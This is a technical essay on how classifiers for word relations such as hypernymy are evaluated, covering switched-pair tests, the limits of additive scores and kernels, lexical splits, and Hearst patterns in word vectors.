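| Verb and third-person form | accept, accepts | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Verb and past tense | know, knew | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The classifiers still found most of the true pairs, but several also accepted many unrelated ones. For example, the classifier for third-person forms accepted (have, works), where both words are in suitable forms but come from different verbs. This is much the same error as accepting (rifle, animal), since each word fits its slot but the two don't belong together.

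The make-up of the training data may explain why parts and wholes did so badly. Four of the nine relations join two nouns: hypernyms, parts, plurals and collective nouns. Excluding hypernyms, about 89% of the noun pairs join a whole and a part. A classifier could therefore do well in training by accepting most noun pairs that lack a category word. Random noun pairs usually lack one too, and Vylomova and colleagues report that the classifier accepted many of them, such as (series, radio).

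However, the exact figure of 0.13 is doubtful. The nine relations have 8,355 pairs, a third of which is 2,785, and adding the random pairs doubles that to 5,570. About 942 of these should be true whole-part pairs, so a classifier that accepted every pair in the test set would have a precision of 0.17, already higher than 0.13. The test set may have contained more random pairs than the description implies. The low precision fits the errors the researchers describe, but the exact number can't be checked against the stated sizes.

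### Why hypernyms did well against random pairs

The hypernym classifier more likely reached 0.95 because random pairs seldom contain a category word in the right slot than because it had learned the relation. This is an inference, since Vylomova and colleagues did not count such words, but the numbers make it plausible.

A third of the hypernym pairs is 391, and a recall of 0.92 means that the classifier accepted about 360 of them. Its precision of 0.95 means that it also accepted about 19 false pairs. Even if all 19 were random pairs, they would be only 0.7% of the 2,785 random pairs in the test set. A classifier that accepted every pair with a category word as y would get the same result if about one random pair in 150 had such a word as y.

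Words sampled by frequency include many verbs and other words that are unlikely to name a category, such as "have", "took" and "started". A classifier that has learned to recognise category words can reject pairs of such words without comparing the two words in each pair. In Shwartz and colleagues' switched pairs, y was always a category word, and their classifier accepted 87% of them. The two classifiers differ in their inputs and training data, so the gap between 0.7% and 87% isn't a precise measure of the effect, but we would expect such a gap if y largely determined the answer.

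For the other relations, a random pair is more likely to contain words of the right type. Many random pairs contain two nouns, and quite a few contain two verbs. This makes the test harder for parts and verb forms than for hypernyms, even if all the classifiers rely on single words to the same extent.

### How precision falls as random pairs are added

The number of random pairs also affects precision, whatever the classifier has learned. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, gives the relationship:

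precision = TPR / (TPR + FPR / r)

The true positive rate (TPR) is recall, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of false pairs that the classifier accepts, and r is the ratio of true pairs to false pairs. If a test set has ten times as many false pairs of the same kind, the classifier accepts about ten times as many of them, so precision falls while recall stays the same.

We can apply this to two of Vylomova and colleagues' classifiers, assuming that all their false positives were random pairs. The first row below has their reported figures, and the others are calculated from it:

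| Number of random pairs | Hypernym precision | Object-and-action precision |
|---|---|---|
| As in the test | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 5 times as many | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| 10 times as many | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| 100 times as many | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Vylomova and colleagues observed such a fall directly in a further experiment, where training and test pairs shared no words. They gradually increased the number of random pairs to five times the size of the original test set. Precision fell quickly, while recall stayed roughly constant. Classifiers that had also seen false pairs in training lost much less precision.

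In practice, the proportion of false pairs can be far higher than in any of these tests. If each of WordNet's 117,798 nouns had ten hypernyms, about one noun pair in 12,000 would be true. A classifier with a recall of 0.92 and a false positive rate of 0.7% would have a precision of about 1% if it searched all those pairs. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) warns more generally that reported precision is too optimistic when a test set has relatively fewer negative cases than real use.

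A fall in precision alone is therefore not evidence of a shortcut, because a model that compares the two words but makes occasional mistakes will also lose precision as the number of false pairs grows. Detecting a shortcut requires knowing which false pairs the model accepts and at what rate. Match error measures this better than precision because it is a false positive rate, so adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't change it systematically.

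A program that builds a taxonomy has to consider switched pairs like (rifle, animal), even though people rarely need to ask about them. Suppose it tries to place each of the 200 BLESS nouns under the 129 category words that appear in the larger portion of the data. That gives 25,800 combinations, of which only 1,185 are listed as true. If the program accepted all the true pairs and 87% of the others, only about 5% of the pairs it accepted would be true, even though it had scored 0.995 on a test with random nouns.

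### What a relatedness detector would score

Failing the switched-pair test is good evidence that a classifier doesn't properly compare x with y. Passing is much weaker evidence that it does, since a model could reject (rifle, animal) just because the words are unrelated.

Suppose a model accepts 90% of related pairs and 5% of unrelated ones, but doesn't distinguish between kinds of relation. If the switched pairs are all unrelated, its recall is 0.90 and its match error is 0.05. It also does well against random pairs, for the same reason. But it is just as likely to accept (animal, dog) or (dog, cat) as (dog, animal).

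Cosine similarity behaves much like this. On LEDS, where most of the false pairs are shuffled true pairs, it slightly outperformed Levy and colleagues' linear and quadratic classifiers. When Shwartz and colleagues compared BLESS hypernym pairs with random pairs, most of their similarity measures had a perfect average precision over the top 100. That score is easier to reach than it sounds, because only the 100 highest-ranked pairs count and the larger portion of BLESS has 1,185 hypernym pairs. Measures such as cosine also ignore the order of the words in a pair, so they can't identify which word is the hypernym.

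The same data became much harder when the false pairs included related words. With all the other BLESS relations as false pairs, the best unsupervised measure had an average precision of only 0.54 over the top 100. In Weeds and colleagues' list of neighbours for cat, for example, dog ranks above animal, so any threshold low enough to accept (cat, animal) also accepts (cat, dog).

Some switched pairs contain related words. Switching the categories of salmon and robin, for instance, could produce (salmon, bird), which a relatedness detector might well accept. But BLESS covers 17 classes of noun, so a random switch will often join words from different areas. A stricter test would switch categories only within the same area, and add reversed pairs and pairs of words from the same class.

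These other kinds of false pair account for many real errors. In *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016) examined the false positives of a classifier that used both word vectors and the phrases that connect two words in text. More than 20% were synonyms, and another 30% were reversed hypernym pairs. A test with switched or random pairs would seldom reveal these two kinds of error, which made up around half of the false positives. Many of the reversed pairs were near-synonyms such as "fiction" and "story", where it isn't clear which word is more general, so some of these errors may be in the labels rather than the classifier.

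## Why can a score added up word by word not tell true pairs from mismatched ones?

A linear classifier that takes in both words still scores each one separately and adds the scores. "Rifle" therefore adds the same amount to the total next to "animal" as next to "weapon". This limits how well such a classifier can do on switched pairs, regardless of the word vectors or training data.

### One number for each word

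With x = (2, 1) and y = (3, 5) again, joining them end to end gives (2, 1, 3, 5). If the weights are (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1), the score is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.4. The first two terms come from x and add up to 0.3, and the last two come from y and add up to 1.1. The classifier never multiplies a number from x by a number from y.

Roller and Erk write this out in general by splitting the weights into a part for each word. The score is then

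s(x, y) = a(x) + b(y)

where a(x) is the weighted sum for x and b(y) the weighted sum for y. Any constant can go into b. This is an additive score. Logistic regression goes on to turn the score into a probability, but a higher score always gives a higher probability, so this doesn't change which pairs can pass a threshold together.

Subtracting the vectors gives the same form. With weights (0.1, 0.2), the difference (1, 4) scores 0.9. Scoring y alone gives 1.3 and scoring x alone gives 0.4, and 1.3 − 0.4 is also 0.9. So a(x) is −0.4 and b(y) is 1.3.

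The difference method is further restricted to using the same weights for both slots, so a word that scores high as y must score equally low as x. In effect, the classifier places all words on a single scale and accepts a pair if y is far enough above x. Viljanen, Airola and Pahikkala (2020) make the same point in *Generalized vec trick for fast learning of pairwise kernel models* about methods that predict which drugs act on which targets.

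The classifier that Roller, Erk and Boleda trained on differences and their squares is an exception. The square (y − x)² expands to y² − 2xy + x², and the −2xy term multiplies the two words' entries together, so the classifier's score isn't additive.

### Crossing two true pairs

Suppose a classifier accepts every pair that scores at least 1.0, and training has given these scores to four words:

- a(dog) = 0.3 and a(rifle) = 0.2
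- b(animal) = 1.0 and b(weapon) = 0.9

The four possible pairs then score as follows:

| | animal | weapon |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| rifle | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The classifier accepts both true pairs, (dog, animal) and (rifle, weapon), but it also accepts both switched pairs. Raising the threshold to 1.25 would exclude the switched pairs, but it would also exclude (rifle, weapon).

Other scores wouldn't solve the problem. The true pairs add up to 1.3 + 1.1 = 2.4, and the switched pairs add up to 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4. The two sums must be equal because each contains the same four numbers:

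s(x₁, y₁) + s(x₂, y₂) = a(x₁) + a(x₂) + b(y₁) + b(y₂) = s(x₁, y₂) + s(x₂, y₁)

Suppose an additive classifier accepts any pair that scores at least a threshold t. If it accepts both true pairs, their scores sum to at least 2t. The two switched pairs have the same sum, so they can't both score below t, and the classifier must accept at least one of them.

Ranking pairs has a similar problem. In the table, (dog, animal) correctly outranks (rifle, animal), but only because "dog" scores higher than "rifle". The same gap wrongly puts (dog, weapon) above (rifle, weapon). Viljanen and colleagues describe the equivalent for medicines, where an additive model that predicts one drug beats another against one target must predict the same for every target.

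Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, examined how common such problems are. If each of two items has one yes-or-no feature, there are 16 ways to assign a yes-or-no answer to the four combinations, and additive scores can reproduce 14 of them. The exceptions are "yes if the features match", as in the dog and rifle table, and "yes if they differ". When Hessel and Lee sampled over five million random logical functions with three features per item, no additive score fitted any of them perfectly.

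### How low can the match error go?

The argument about two pairs also sets a minimum for the match error of a whole test set. Suppose the test set has n true pairs with no repeated words, and it combines every x with every y. It then contains n(n − 1) mismatched pairs.

At recall r, the classifier accepts k = rn of the true pairs. These form k(k − 1)/2 couples, and in each couple the classifier must accept at least one of the two crossings. No crossing belongs to two couples, so nothing is counted twice. The match error is therefore at least

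k(k − 1) / 2n(n − 1)

which is close to r²/2 when n is large. With 100 true pairs and a recall of 0.8, for example, the classifier must accept at least 3,160 of the 9,900 mismatched pairs, or 32%.

An additive score can actually reach this minimum. Here is an example with a threshold of 0:

| | animal (−1) | weapon (−2) | fruit (−3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog (1) | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| rifle (2) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
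| apple (3) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The three true pairs on the diagonal all score 0 and pass. Of the six mismatched pairs, the three below the diagonal pass and the three above it fail. The match error is 0.5, the lowest possible at a recall of 1. But this works only because each category's score exactly cancels the score of its own instance.

A classifier that uses only y does much worse. If it accepts a share r of the category words, it accepts the same share of the true pairs and the same share of the mismatched ones, so its match error equals its recall. The next table compares both cases with the line that Levy and colleagues fitted to their results, match error = 0.935 × recall:

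| Recall | Minimum for an additive score | y alone | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The additive form rules out a perfect result, but at a recall of 0.8 it accounts for a match error of only 0.32. The rest of the 0.75 comes from the particular scores the classifiers learned. If a(x) and b(y) vary independently across the true pairs, the totals for mismatched pairs have the same distribution as the totals for true pairs, and match error will be about equal to recall. Match error can fall well below recall only if the two scores offset each other, as in the staircase above, and learning only what instances and categories look like doesn't produce this.

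The comparison is imperfect because the minimum assumes that no word repeats. The real test sets repeat their category words, which can lower the minimum. For example, the earlier rule that accepted only "animal" had a match error of 0.1 at a recall of 0.6, below the 0.18 in the table. A lower minimum would account for less of the observed error.

The line was also fitted to all of Levy and colleagues' classifiers together, so the figure of 0.75 doesn't measure only linear classifiers that used both words. Some classifiers used only x or only y, so their match error could hardly have been far from their recall. Others used a quadratic kernel, to which the minimum doesn't apply. But the points for all the classifiers lay close to the line, so the linear ones that used both words can't, in general, have been near the minimum.

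### What would an ideal score contain?

The best possible classifier would ask how much more common a pair is among true pairs than among false ones. The logarithm of that ratio splits exactly into three parts:

log [P(x, y | true) / P(x, y | false)] =

- log [P(x | true) / P(x | false)], which depends only on x
- plus log [P(y | true) / P(y | false)], which depends only on y
- plus PMI_true(x, y) − PMI_false(x, y), which depends on both

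PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. It measures how much more often two words occur together than they would if someone paired them independently:

PMI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

PMI_true uses probabilities among true pairs, and PMI_false uses probabilities among false pairs. By the definition of PMI, within each class, a pair's probability is the product of its two words' probabilities and the exponential of their PMI. Dividing one class's pair probability by the other's and taking the logarithm gives the three parts of the split.

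The first two parts have the form a(x) + b(y), so an additive score can represent them fully. They are also the parts used by a naive Bayes classifier, which assumes that features are independent within each class and adds one log ratio per feature (*Discriminative classification with generative features*, 2025). Zhao and Wegkamp (2014), in *Semiparametric Gaussian copula classification*, derive a similar split for continuous variables with a particular kind of dependence. They call the sum of the single-variable terms the "naive Bayes part" and the remainder, which reflects how the variables depend on each other, the "copula part".

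The part for y equals the log-odds of the per-word prior for y minus the log-odds of a true pair in the whole dataset. Suppose the prior for "animal" is 0.90 in a dataset where, as in BLESS, about 9% of the pairs are true. The odds of a true pair are 9 to 1 when y is "animal" and about 1 to 10 overall, so seeing "animal" multiplies the odds by about 89. An ideal classifier for that dataset would use this information, and an additive one can too.

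Switching pairs removes the information in individual words if the false pairs in a test use the same words as the true ones, equally often and in the same slots. Then P(x | true) = P(x | false) and P(y | true) = P(y | false), so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and only the joint part of the ideal score remains. A classifier trained on the original data will still add its large bonus for "animal", but equally to the true pair (dog, animal) and the mismatched pair (rifle, animal).

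If the false pairs come from pairing the words at random, PMI_false is also 0, and the ideal score is PMI_true. For example, let (dog, animal) and (rifle, weapon) each make up half of the true pairs. Random pairing gives each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2 for (dog, animal) and 0 / 0.25 = 0 for (rifle, animal). Each individual word has a ratio of 1.

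Liao, Moyer and colleagues (2020), in *DEMI*, use this result to estimate how strongly two variables depend on each other. They train a classifier to tell real pairs from randomly re-paired ones. The ideal classifier's log-odds equal the PMI plus a constant that depends on the proportion of real pairs. To get the estimate, they average the trained classifier's log-odds over real pairs and subtract the constant. *Controlling Dependence in Implicit Generative Models via Spread Mutual Information* (2026) proves the same identity for equal numbers of real and re-paired items. An additive classifier would be of little use here because it scores each variable separately, and PMI reflects only how their values occur together.

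### Levy and colleagues' kernel argument

Levy and colleagues reached the same conclusion about linear classifiers through a different calculation. A support vector machine can score a test pair by comparing it with certain training pairs, using a similarity function called the kernel. It multiplies each similarity by a weight, then adds the results for true training pairs and subtracts those for false ones.

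Let (x, y) be the test pair and (xₛ, yₛ) a training pair. The dot product x · xₛ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and for vectors of length 1, which Levy and colleagues used, it equals the cosine. When the vectors are joined end to end, the linear kernel is

K = x · xₛ + y · yₛ

It measures how similar the two x words are and how similar the two y words are, then adds the results. For differences, the kernel is

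K = x · xₛ + y · yₛ − x · yₛ − y · xₛ

The two new terms lower the similarity when the x of one pair resembles the y of the other. But every term in both kernels compares a word from the test pair with a word from the training pair. Neither kernel contains x · y, which would compare the two words of the test pair with each other. Levy and colleagues conclude that the classifier cannot detect whether x and y are related.

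Linear kernels give the same additive form. Each term involves either x or y from the test pair, so summing over all the training pairs gives one number for x and one for y. Shwartz and colleagues later reported a fairly common view that supervised methods of this kind fail to capture the relation between the two words.

### Do quadratic kernels have the same flaw?

Levy and colleagues extend the argument to polynomial kernels, on the grounds that these also lack x · y. This part of the argument is wrong as a statement about what the classifiers can represent. The quadratic kernel on joined vectors is the square of the linear one:

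(x · xₛ + y · yₛ)² = (x · xₛ)² + 2(x · xₛ)(y · yₛ) + (y · yₛ)²

The middle term is large only if x resembles xₛ and y resembles yₛ, so it depends on the two words jointly even though x · y doesn't appear.

Suppose a classifier has four equally weighted training pairs and has to label (cat, animal). Let the similarity be 0.8 between cat and dog, 0.1 between cat and rifle, and 0.2 between animal and weapon.

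| Training pair | Label | x · xₛ | y · yₛ | Linear kernel | Quadratic kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (dog, animal) | true | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.24 |
| (rifle, weapon) | true | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| (dog, weapon) | false | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| (rifle, animal) | false | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.21 |

For (cat, animal), adding the true rows and subtracting the false ones gives 0 with the linear kernel and 1.12 with the quadratic kernel. For (cat, weapon), the same calculation gives 0 and −1.12. The linear classifier can't distinguish the two pairs, while the quadratic one gets both right without comparing "cat" with "animal". It has learned that things like dogs go with "animal" and things like rifles go with "weapon".

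Viljanen and colleagues list the features that a quadratic kernel uses implicitly, which include every product of an entry of x with an entry of y. The dot product x · y is a sum of such products, so a quadratic classifier could learn to compute it. The middle term alone, without its factor of 2, is the Kronecker product kernel. *Scalable Pairwise Kernel Learning with Stochastic Vec Trick* (2026) describes it as the simplest kernel that models interactions between the two items.

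Hessel and Lee tested almost exactly this point. They generated pairs of random vectors and labelled each pair by whether its dot product was positive or negative, leaving out pairs with a dot product close to 0. They then used random transformations to turn each pair into two longer lists of different lengths, so that a model couldn't just match up the entries. With 5,000 examples in total, a linear classifier got 52.8% of the test pairs right, close to chance. A support vector machine with a polynomial kernel got 99.6% right, and a neural network got 99.0%.

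Hessel and Lee also checked that the two successful models owed their accuracy to interactions. They ran each model on every combination of first and second items in the test set and computed the closest additive approximation to its scores. The approximation for a pair is its first item's average score plus its second item's average score, minus the overall average. With these approximations in place of the original scores, accuracy fell to 49.4% for the support vector machine and 53.8% for the neural network.

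Levy and colleagues' quadratic classifiers may have fallen near the same line as the linear ones because they had too little data. Two vectors of 500 numbers have 250,000 products, while the five datasets had between 1,692 and 14,547 pairs, and the lexical split discarded about half of those. The datasets also may not have required the classifiers to use these products. The example with cats works because its training data contain (dog, weapon) and (rifle, animal) as false pairs, whereas most of the false pairs in BLESS are of other kinds.

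Other results show that a model that can use interactions may not use them much. Viljanen and colleagues compared kernels on four biological datasets and found that non-linear ones didn't always improve on linear ones. Hessel and Lee replaced the best non-additive model's scores with an additive approximation of them, and performance stayed essentially the same on six of the seven image-and-text tasks they studied.

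A hidden layer has only partly helped with word pairs. It is a set of intermediate units in a neural network, each of which applies a non-linear function to a weighted sum of the inputs. This allows interactions between the two words. For example, a unit could add 1 if x is an animal and 1 if y is "animal", subtract 1, and output the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It would output 1 for (dog, animal) but 0 for (rifle, animal) and (dog, weapon). A second unit could do the same for weapons.

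Shwartz and Dagan (2016), in *Path-based vs. Distributional Information in Recognizing Lexical Semantic Relations*, gave the joined vectors to both a linear classifier and a network with one hidden layer. On ROOT09, the dataset whose false pairs include switched ones, the linear classifier had an F1 of 0.25 for hypernyms and the network had 0.45. The linear classifier's F1 for members of the same class was 0.91, so its difficulty was specific to hypernyms. Shwartz and Dagan attribute this difficulty to the switched pairs.

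The network still relied heavily on single words. Shwartz and Dagan examined 562 ROOT09 pairs that it got wrong but a model with access to connecting phrases got right. In 405 of them (72%), the network had chosen the most frequent label of one of the words, usually the second word, y. For example, it classified (toaster, vehicle) as a hypernym pair because that was the usual label for pairs with "vehicle".

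### Why can an additive classifier still score 0.8 on LEDS?

Most false pairs in LEDS reuse words from the true pairs, so additive classifiers should struggle with them. Yet Roller and Erk report F1 scores on LEDS of 0.794 for joined vectors and 0.805 for vector differences, with no words shared between training and test pairs. Levy and colleagues' linear support vector machines scored 0.745 and 0.769.

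These scores are consistent with the analysis, because a classifier can have an F1 of 0.8 and still make many mistakes. If the scores in the first example were a(dog) = 0.5, a(rifle) = 0.1, b(animal) = 0.6 and b(weapon) = 1.0, with the threshold still at 1.0, both true pairs would score 1.1 and pass. The switched pair (dog, weapon) would score 1.5 and also pass, but (rifle, animal) would score 0.7 and fail. Three of the four answers would be right, with a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of exactly 0.8.

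LEDS also has reversed pairs, such as (leader, pope), which an additive classifier can reject because the words are in the wrong slots. The next table shows what an F1 of 0.8 implies at different levels of recall. The last column assumes that a third of the false pairs are reversed, as Baroni and colleagues describe, and that the classifier rejects all the reversed pairs.

| Recall | Share of all false pairs accepted | Share of shuffled pairs accepted |
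|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A classifier with an F1 of 0.8 on LEDS could therefore accept anywhere from under a third to three quarters of the shuffled pairs.

The 0.30 in the last row can be below 0.32 because that minimum applies only to a fully crossed test. LEDS shuffles the true pairs only once, which constrains an additive score much less. In the staircase example, one shuffle might produce (dog, weapon), (rifle, fruit) and (apple, animal) as the only false pairs. The staircase scores would then get five of the six pairs right, wrongly accepting only (apple, animal). Pairing every x with every y would reveal the other errors.

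The reversed pairs probably matter more than this in practice. Without them, every word's prior would be about 0.5, so logistic regression would do best by giving every pair the same score. That would give an F1 of at most 0.667, well below the reported scores.

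## Do the classifiers memorise words or learn what category words look like?

An additive classifier gives each y a score of its own, but the algebra doesn't say where that score comes from. A word like "appliance" might score high for any of these reasons:

- The classifier memorised it, because "appliance" was usually a right answer in training.
- Its vector lies near those of category words from training, such as "device". Shwartz and colleagues suggest this explanation.
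- It occurs in phrases typical of category words, such as "appliances like toasters" or "appliances such as toasters". This is the explanation of Roller and Erk.

Memorising can't help with a word that was missing from training, while the other two can. A lexical split keeps the training and test vocabularies apart, so it should show how much memorising contributes.

### How much of the fall is memorising?

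On BLESS, Levy and colleagues' best F1 fell by about 30 points under a lexical split, so memorised words probably accounted for much of the original score. They can't have accounted for all of it, because a classifier given only y still did far better on new words than accepting every pair would. Levy and colleagues therefore held that the classifiers both memorise words they have seen and recognise category words they haven't.

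The size of the fall is a poor measure of memorising, because other kinds of model fall too. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* compared three models on both kinds of split. One used the joined word vectors, one used only the phrases that connect x and y in text, and one used both. These are their F1 scores:

| Input | Random split | Lexical split |
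|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 0.746 | 0.637 |
| Connecting phrases | 0.761 | 0.660 |
| Both | 0.901 | 0.700 |

The model with connecting phrases doesn't receive x or y, so it can't store a label for either word. It still lost 10 points, almost as many as the model with word vectors. The paper attributes this loss to phrases that are too general. On the random split, the model learned specific phrases, such as "X is a Y published", which fits magazines. On the lexical split, it learned only "X is a Y", which also matches remarks like "chocolate is a big problem". (A phrase about publishing does point to a few particular y words, so some memorising may have come in by this route.)

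The lexical split also discarded 60% of the 70,679 pairs, which reduced the training set from 49,475 pairs to 20,335.

A lexical split also prevents the test from measuring some legitimate knowledge. A classifier with a quadratic kernel, for example, can learn which x words go with "animal" and use this to label (cat, animal). But if "animal" appears in training, no test pair can contain it, so this knowledge cannot improve the test score.

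*Improving Hypernymy Detection* argues that real applications usually involve at least one word the model has already seen, and that a word's prior is useful information there. Vulić and colleagues agree, and published their ratings with both kinds of split. On the lexical split, almost all their least-squares models failed to beat a plain similarity measure that needs no training. But verbs also made up 26% of the test pairs in that split instead of 17%, and similarity works better on verbs.

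### Two lexical splits with different results

When Shwartz and colleagues repeated the lexical split on their own datasets, performance did not fall dramatically. They attributed the difference from Levy and colleagues' results to the amount of training data. By their account, Levy and colleagues discarded about half of the pairs and divided the rest equally between training and testing. Shwartz and colleagues discarded about 30% and used roughly 90% of the rest for training.

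Both figures follow from how many words go to each side. If a share q of the words goes to training and pairs combine words independently, then q² of the pairs contain only training words, (1 − q)² contain only test words, and the remaining 2q(1 − q) are mixed:

| Share of words for training | Training pairs | Test pairs | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 4% | 32% |

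An uneven split of the vocabulary thus discards fewer pairs and gives the classifier about two and a half times as many to learn from. But it leaves a small test set, which makes the score less certain.

The explanation is plausible, but Shwartz and colleagues didn't test it in isolation. They measured average precision over the top 100 pairs instead of F1, used different word vectors, and separated hypernyms from one other relation at a time. They also gave no scores for the lexical split, so the size of the undramatic fall is unknown. Roller and colleagues saw a large fall with joined vectors, even though they held out one BLESS noun at a time and so probably kept most of their training data. Training the same classifier on large and small samples of the same lexical split would show how much the amount of training data matters.

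Their other evidence against pure memorising is firmer. The best classifier had an average precision of 0.873 on the WordNet pairs of Weeds and colleagues, where each word occurs at most once in each slot. About half of those pairs are true, so a random ranking would get about 0.5.

### Regions of category words

Shwartz and colleagues proposed that the classifiers learn which region of vector space contains the prototypical hypernyms. For a linear classifier, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. In their example, "device" was in the BLESS training set and "appliance" was in the test set. The two words occur in similar contexts and so have similar vectors, which means that weights that give "device" a high score will tend to give "appliance" one too.

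Roller and colleagues had already found signs of such regions in 2014. They traced the weights of their classifier back to the original context words and picked out the 250 that most strongly indicated a hypernym. One of the authors then sorted them by hand:

| Kind of context word | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of artefacts | 80 | repair, mechanical |
| Typical of animals | 58 | parasite, extinct |
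| Typical of vegetables | 14 | flora, nutrient |
| General | 49 | find, worthy |
| No clear interpretation | 49 | thee, enigmatic |

About 60% of these words belong to the subjects BLESS covers. A classifier that relies on them should do well on a new word for a kind of animal or tool, but they do little to help it recognise "ideology" as a category. Roller and colleagues doubted that these features would indicate hypernyms everywhere.

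Category words also seem to have something in common across subjects. Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2018), in *Instantiation*, studied pairs that join a named entity to its category, such as (Mumbai, city). When they grouped the vectors of all these words by similarity, the main division separated people from places or things. With more groups, however, category words tended to gather in one of them. That group was mainly professions and social roles, like "musician" and "minister", so subject still influenced the grouping.

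### Hearst patterns

Roller and Erk looked for what category words have in common and found phrases that linguists had used for this purpose since the early 1990s. Hearst (1992), in *Automatic Acquisition of Hyponyms from Large Text Corpora*, starts from a sentence about the bow lute, "such as the Bambara ndang". A reader who has never heard of a Bambara ndang can still infer that it is a kind of bow lute. Hearst listed several constructions that support this inference, now known as Hearst patterns:

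- Y such as X
- such Y as X
- X and other Y, or X or other Y
- Y including X
- Y, especially X

A match is good evidence because it contains both words of the pair, but matches are rare. In 8.6 million words of an encyclopedia, Hearst found 7,067 sentences with "such as". Only 152 relations met her conditions, mainly that neither noun had a modifier. Allowing some two-word phrases raised the number to 330. Some matches were also misleading. For example, "institutions such as the king" doesn't make a king an institution in the usual sense.

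### Which contexts do the weights resemble?

Roller and Erk trained logistic regression on joined vectors, then examined the half of the weights that applies to y. They first looked for the words whose vectors were most similar to these weights. They reasoned that if the classifier had only memorised its training words, those words should fill the list, but few of them appeared. On BLESS, the five nearest words were goods, lifeform, item, equipment and herbivore.

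This is weaker evidence against memorising than it looks. The vocabulary had 250,000 words, far more than any of the datasets, so many words from outside a dataset could lie closer to the classifier's weights than the words in it. Weights that store the scores of fifty category words will also point in a direction those words share, and a general word like "item" may be nearer to that direction than any of the fifty.

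The next comparison was with contexts. Roller and Erk had built their vectors from a table that records how strongly each word is associated with each of a million grammatical contexts. One context, for example, is being followed by "such as" and "ship". They then compressed the table so that every word and every context had its own list of 300 numbers. The dot product of a word's list and a context's list approximates the original association between them:

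association(y, c) ≈ y · c

The classifier's score for y is also a dot product, between y and the weights. So if the weights point in the same direction as the context "such as ship", words more strongly associated with phrases like "vehicles such as ships" will score higher.

Roller and Erk used four of the five datasets that Levy and colleagues studied. Here is how many of the six contexts nearest to the weights contain "such as" or "including", with examples.

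| Dataset | "Such as" or "including" | Examples from the top six |
|---|---|---|
| BLESS | 6 of 6 | such as submarine, such as seal |
| Levy 2014 | 6 of 6 | such as tooth, including finger |
| LEDS | 2 of 6 | such as animal, many |
| Turney | 1 of 6 | such as honey, unconstrained |

Roller and Erk's claim that nearly all the learned features are Hearst patterns holds for BLESS and the medical pairs of Levy 2014, but less so for LEDS and Turney. They explain that LEDS uses the same words in true and false pairs, so the contexts of y are weak predictors of the label, and that Turney mixes many relations, with pairs like (honey, sweetness). When they retrained on Turney with only the hypernym pairs labelled true, "such as" contexts ranked highest.

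The same phrases appeared, which is remarkable because the classifier had received only word vectors and yes-or-no labels. However, the lists rank the contexts without showing how close they are to the weights, and even the nearest of a million contexts could be fairly far from them. The contexts are also tied to particular subjects. "Such as submarine" and "such as seal" suit a dataset about vehicles and animals, so the weights may be detecting the kinds of categories in BLESS more than categories in general.

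### Weaker signs in an earlier analysis

Levy and colleagues had seen traces of the same thing a year before. They used uncompressed vectors that record which words occur within two positions of the target, and trained a logistic regression that sets most weights to zero. Each remaining weight then belongs to a readable context. Among the strongest for y were:

- BLESS: "other" just before the word, "such" just after it, "any" two places before
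- LEDS: "any" and "every" just before, "kinds" two places before (as in "kinds of animals")
- Turney: "such" and "including" just after, "types" two places before
- Levy 2014: "psychosomatic" and "unidentified" just before, and "any"

For x, they often found the other end of the pattern, such as "such" two places before the word.

The lists mix words that generally signal a category with words that reflect the dataset's subject. "Psychosomatic" ranks high for the medical pairs because y is often "symptom" there. Levy and colleagues report pattern words for every dataset, but "such", "other" and "including" appear in their printed lists only for BLESS and Turney. The classifiers also trained on each full dataset, so the weights can't show which of these features would carry over to new words.

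Roller and Erk give two reasons why the signs were fainter. The first is that uncompressed vectors treat every context as unrelated to every other, so the classifier can't generalise from one context to a similar one. The second is that the earlier vectors recorded "such" as a neighbouring word, while Roller and Erk's recorded "such as" as a grammatical link to a particular noun.

### Half of a pattern

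A Hearst pattern is evidence about a pair, but a word vector describes one word. Suppose a text contains these two phrases:

- animals such as dogs
- weapons such as rifles

In "animals such as dogs" and "weapons such as rifles", a window of two words gives "animals" and "weapons" the same contexts, with "such" just after and "as" two places after. "Dogs" and "rifles" both get "as" just before and "such" two places before. Swapping the instances to make "animals such as rifles" and "weapons such as dogs" leaves every word's contexts unchanged. The vectors record that "animals" filled the first slot of the pattern and "rifles" the second, but not whether they did so in the same sentence.

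Levy and colleagues made this point about "y such as x", and suspected that the contexts of single words may lack the information to relate one word to another. A classifier, however complex, could not recover the pairing from these pattern contexts alone. It would have to use other contexts, for instance ones showing that dogs and animals both eat.

*Hearst Patterns Revisited* (Roller, Kiela and Nickel, 2018) keeps track of which words occur together by working directly from the pattern matches. One of its scores is the PMI of x and y among all matches, with negative values set to 0. This score depends on how often x is the instance, how often y is the category, and how often the two appear in the same match. Separate word vectors can keep the first two counts but lose the third. Suppose a text yields 100 matches, 20 with "animal" as the category and 10 with "rifle" as the instance. Chance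 pairing would produce two matches for (rifle, animal), but the text contains none. The two totals alone give a classifier no basis for rejecting the pair, because both words are frequent in their roles.

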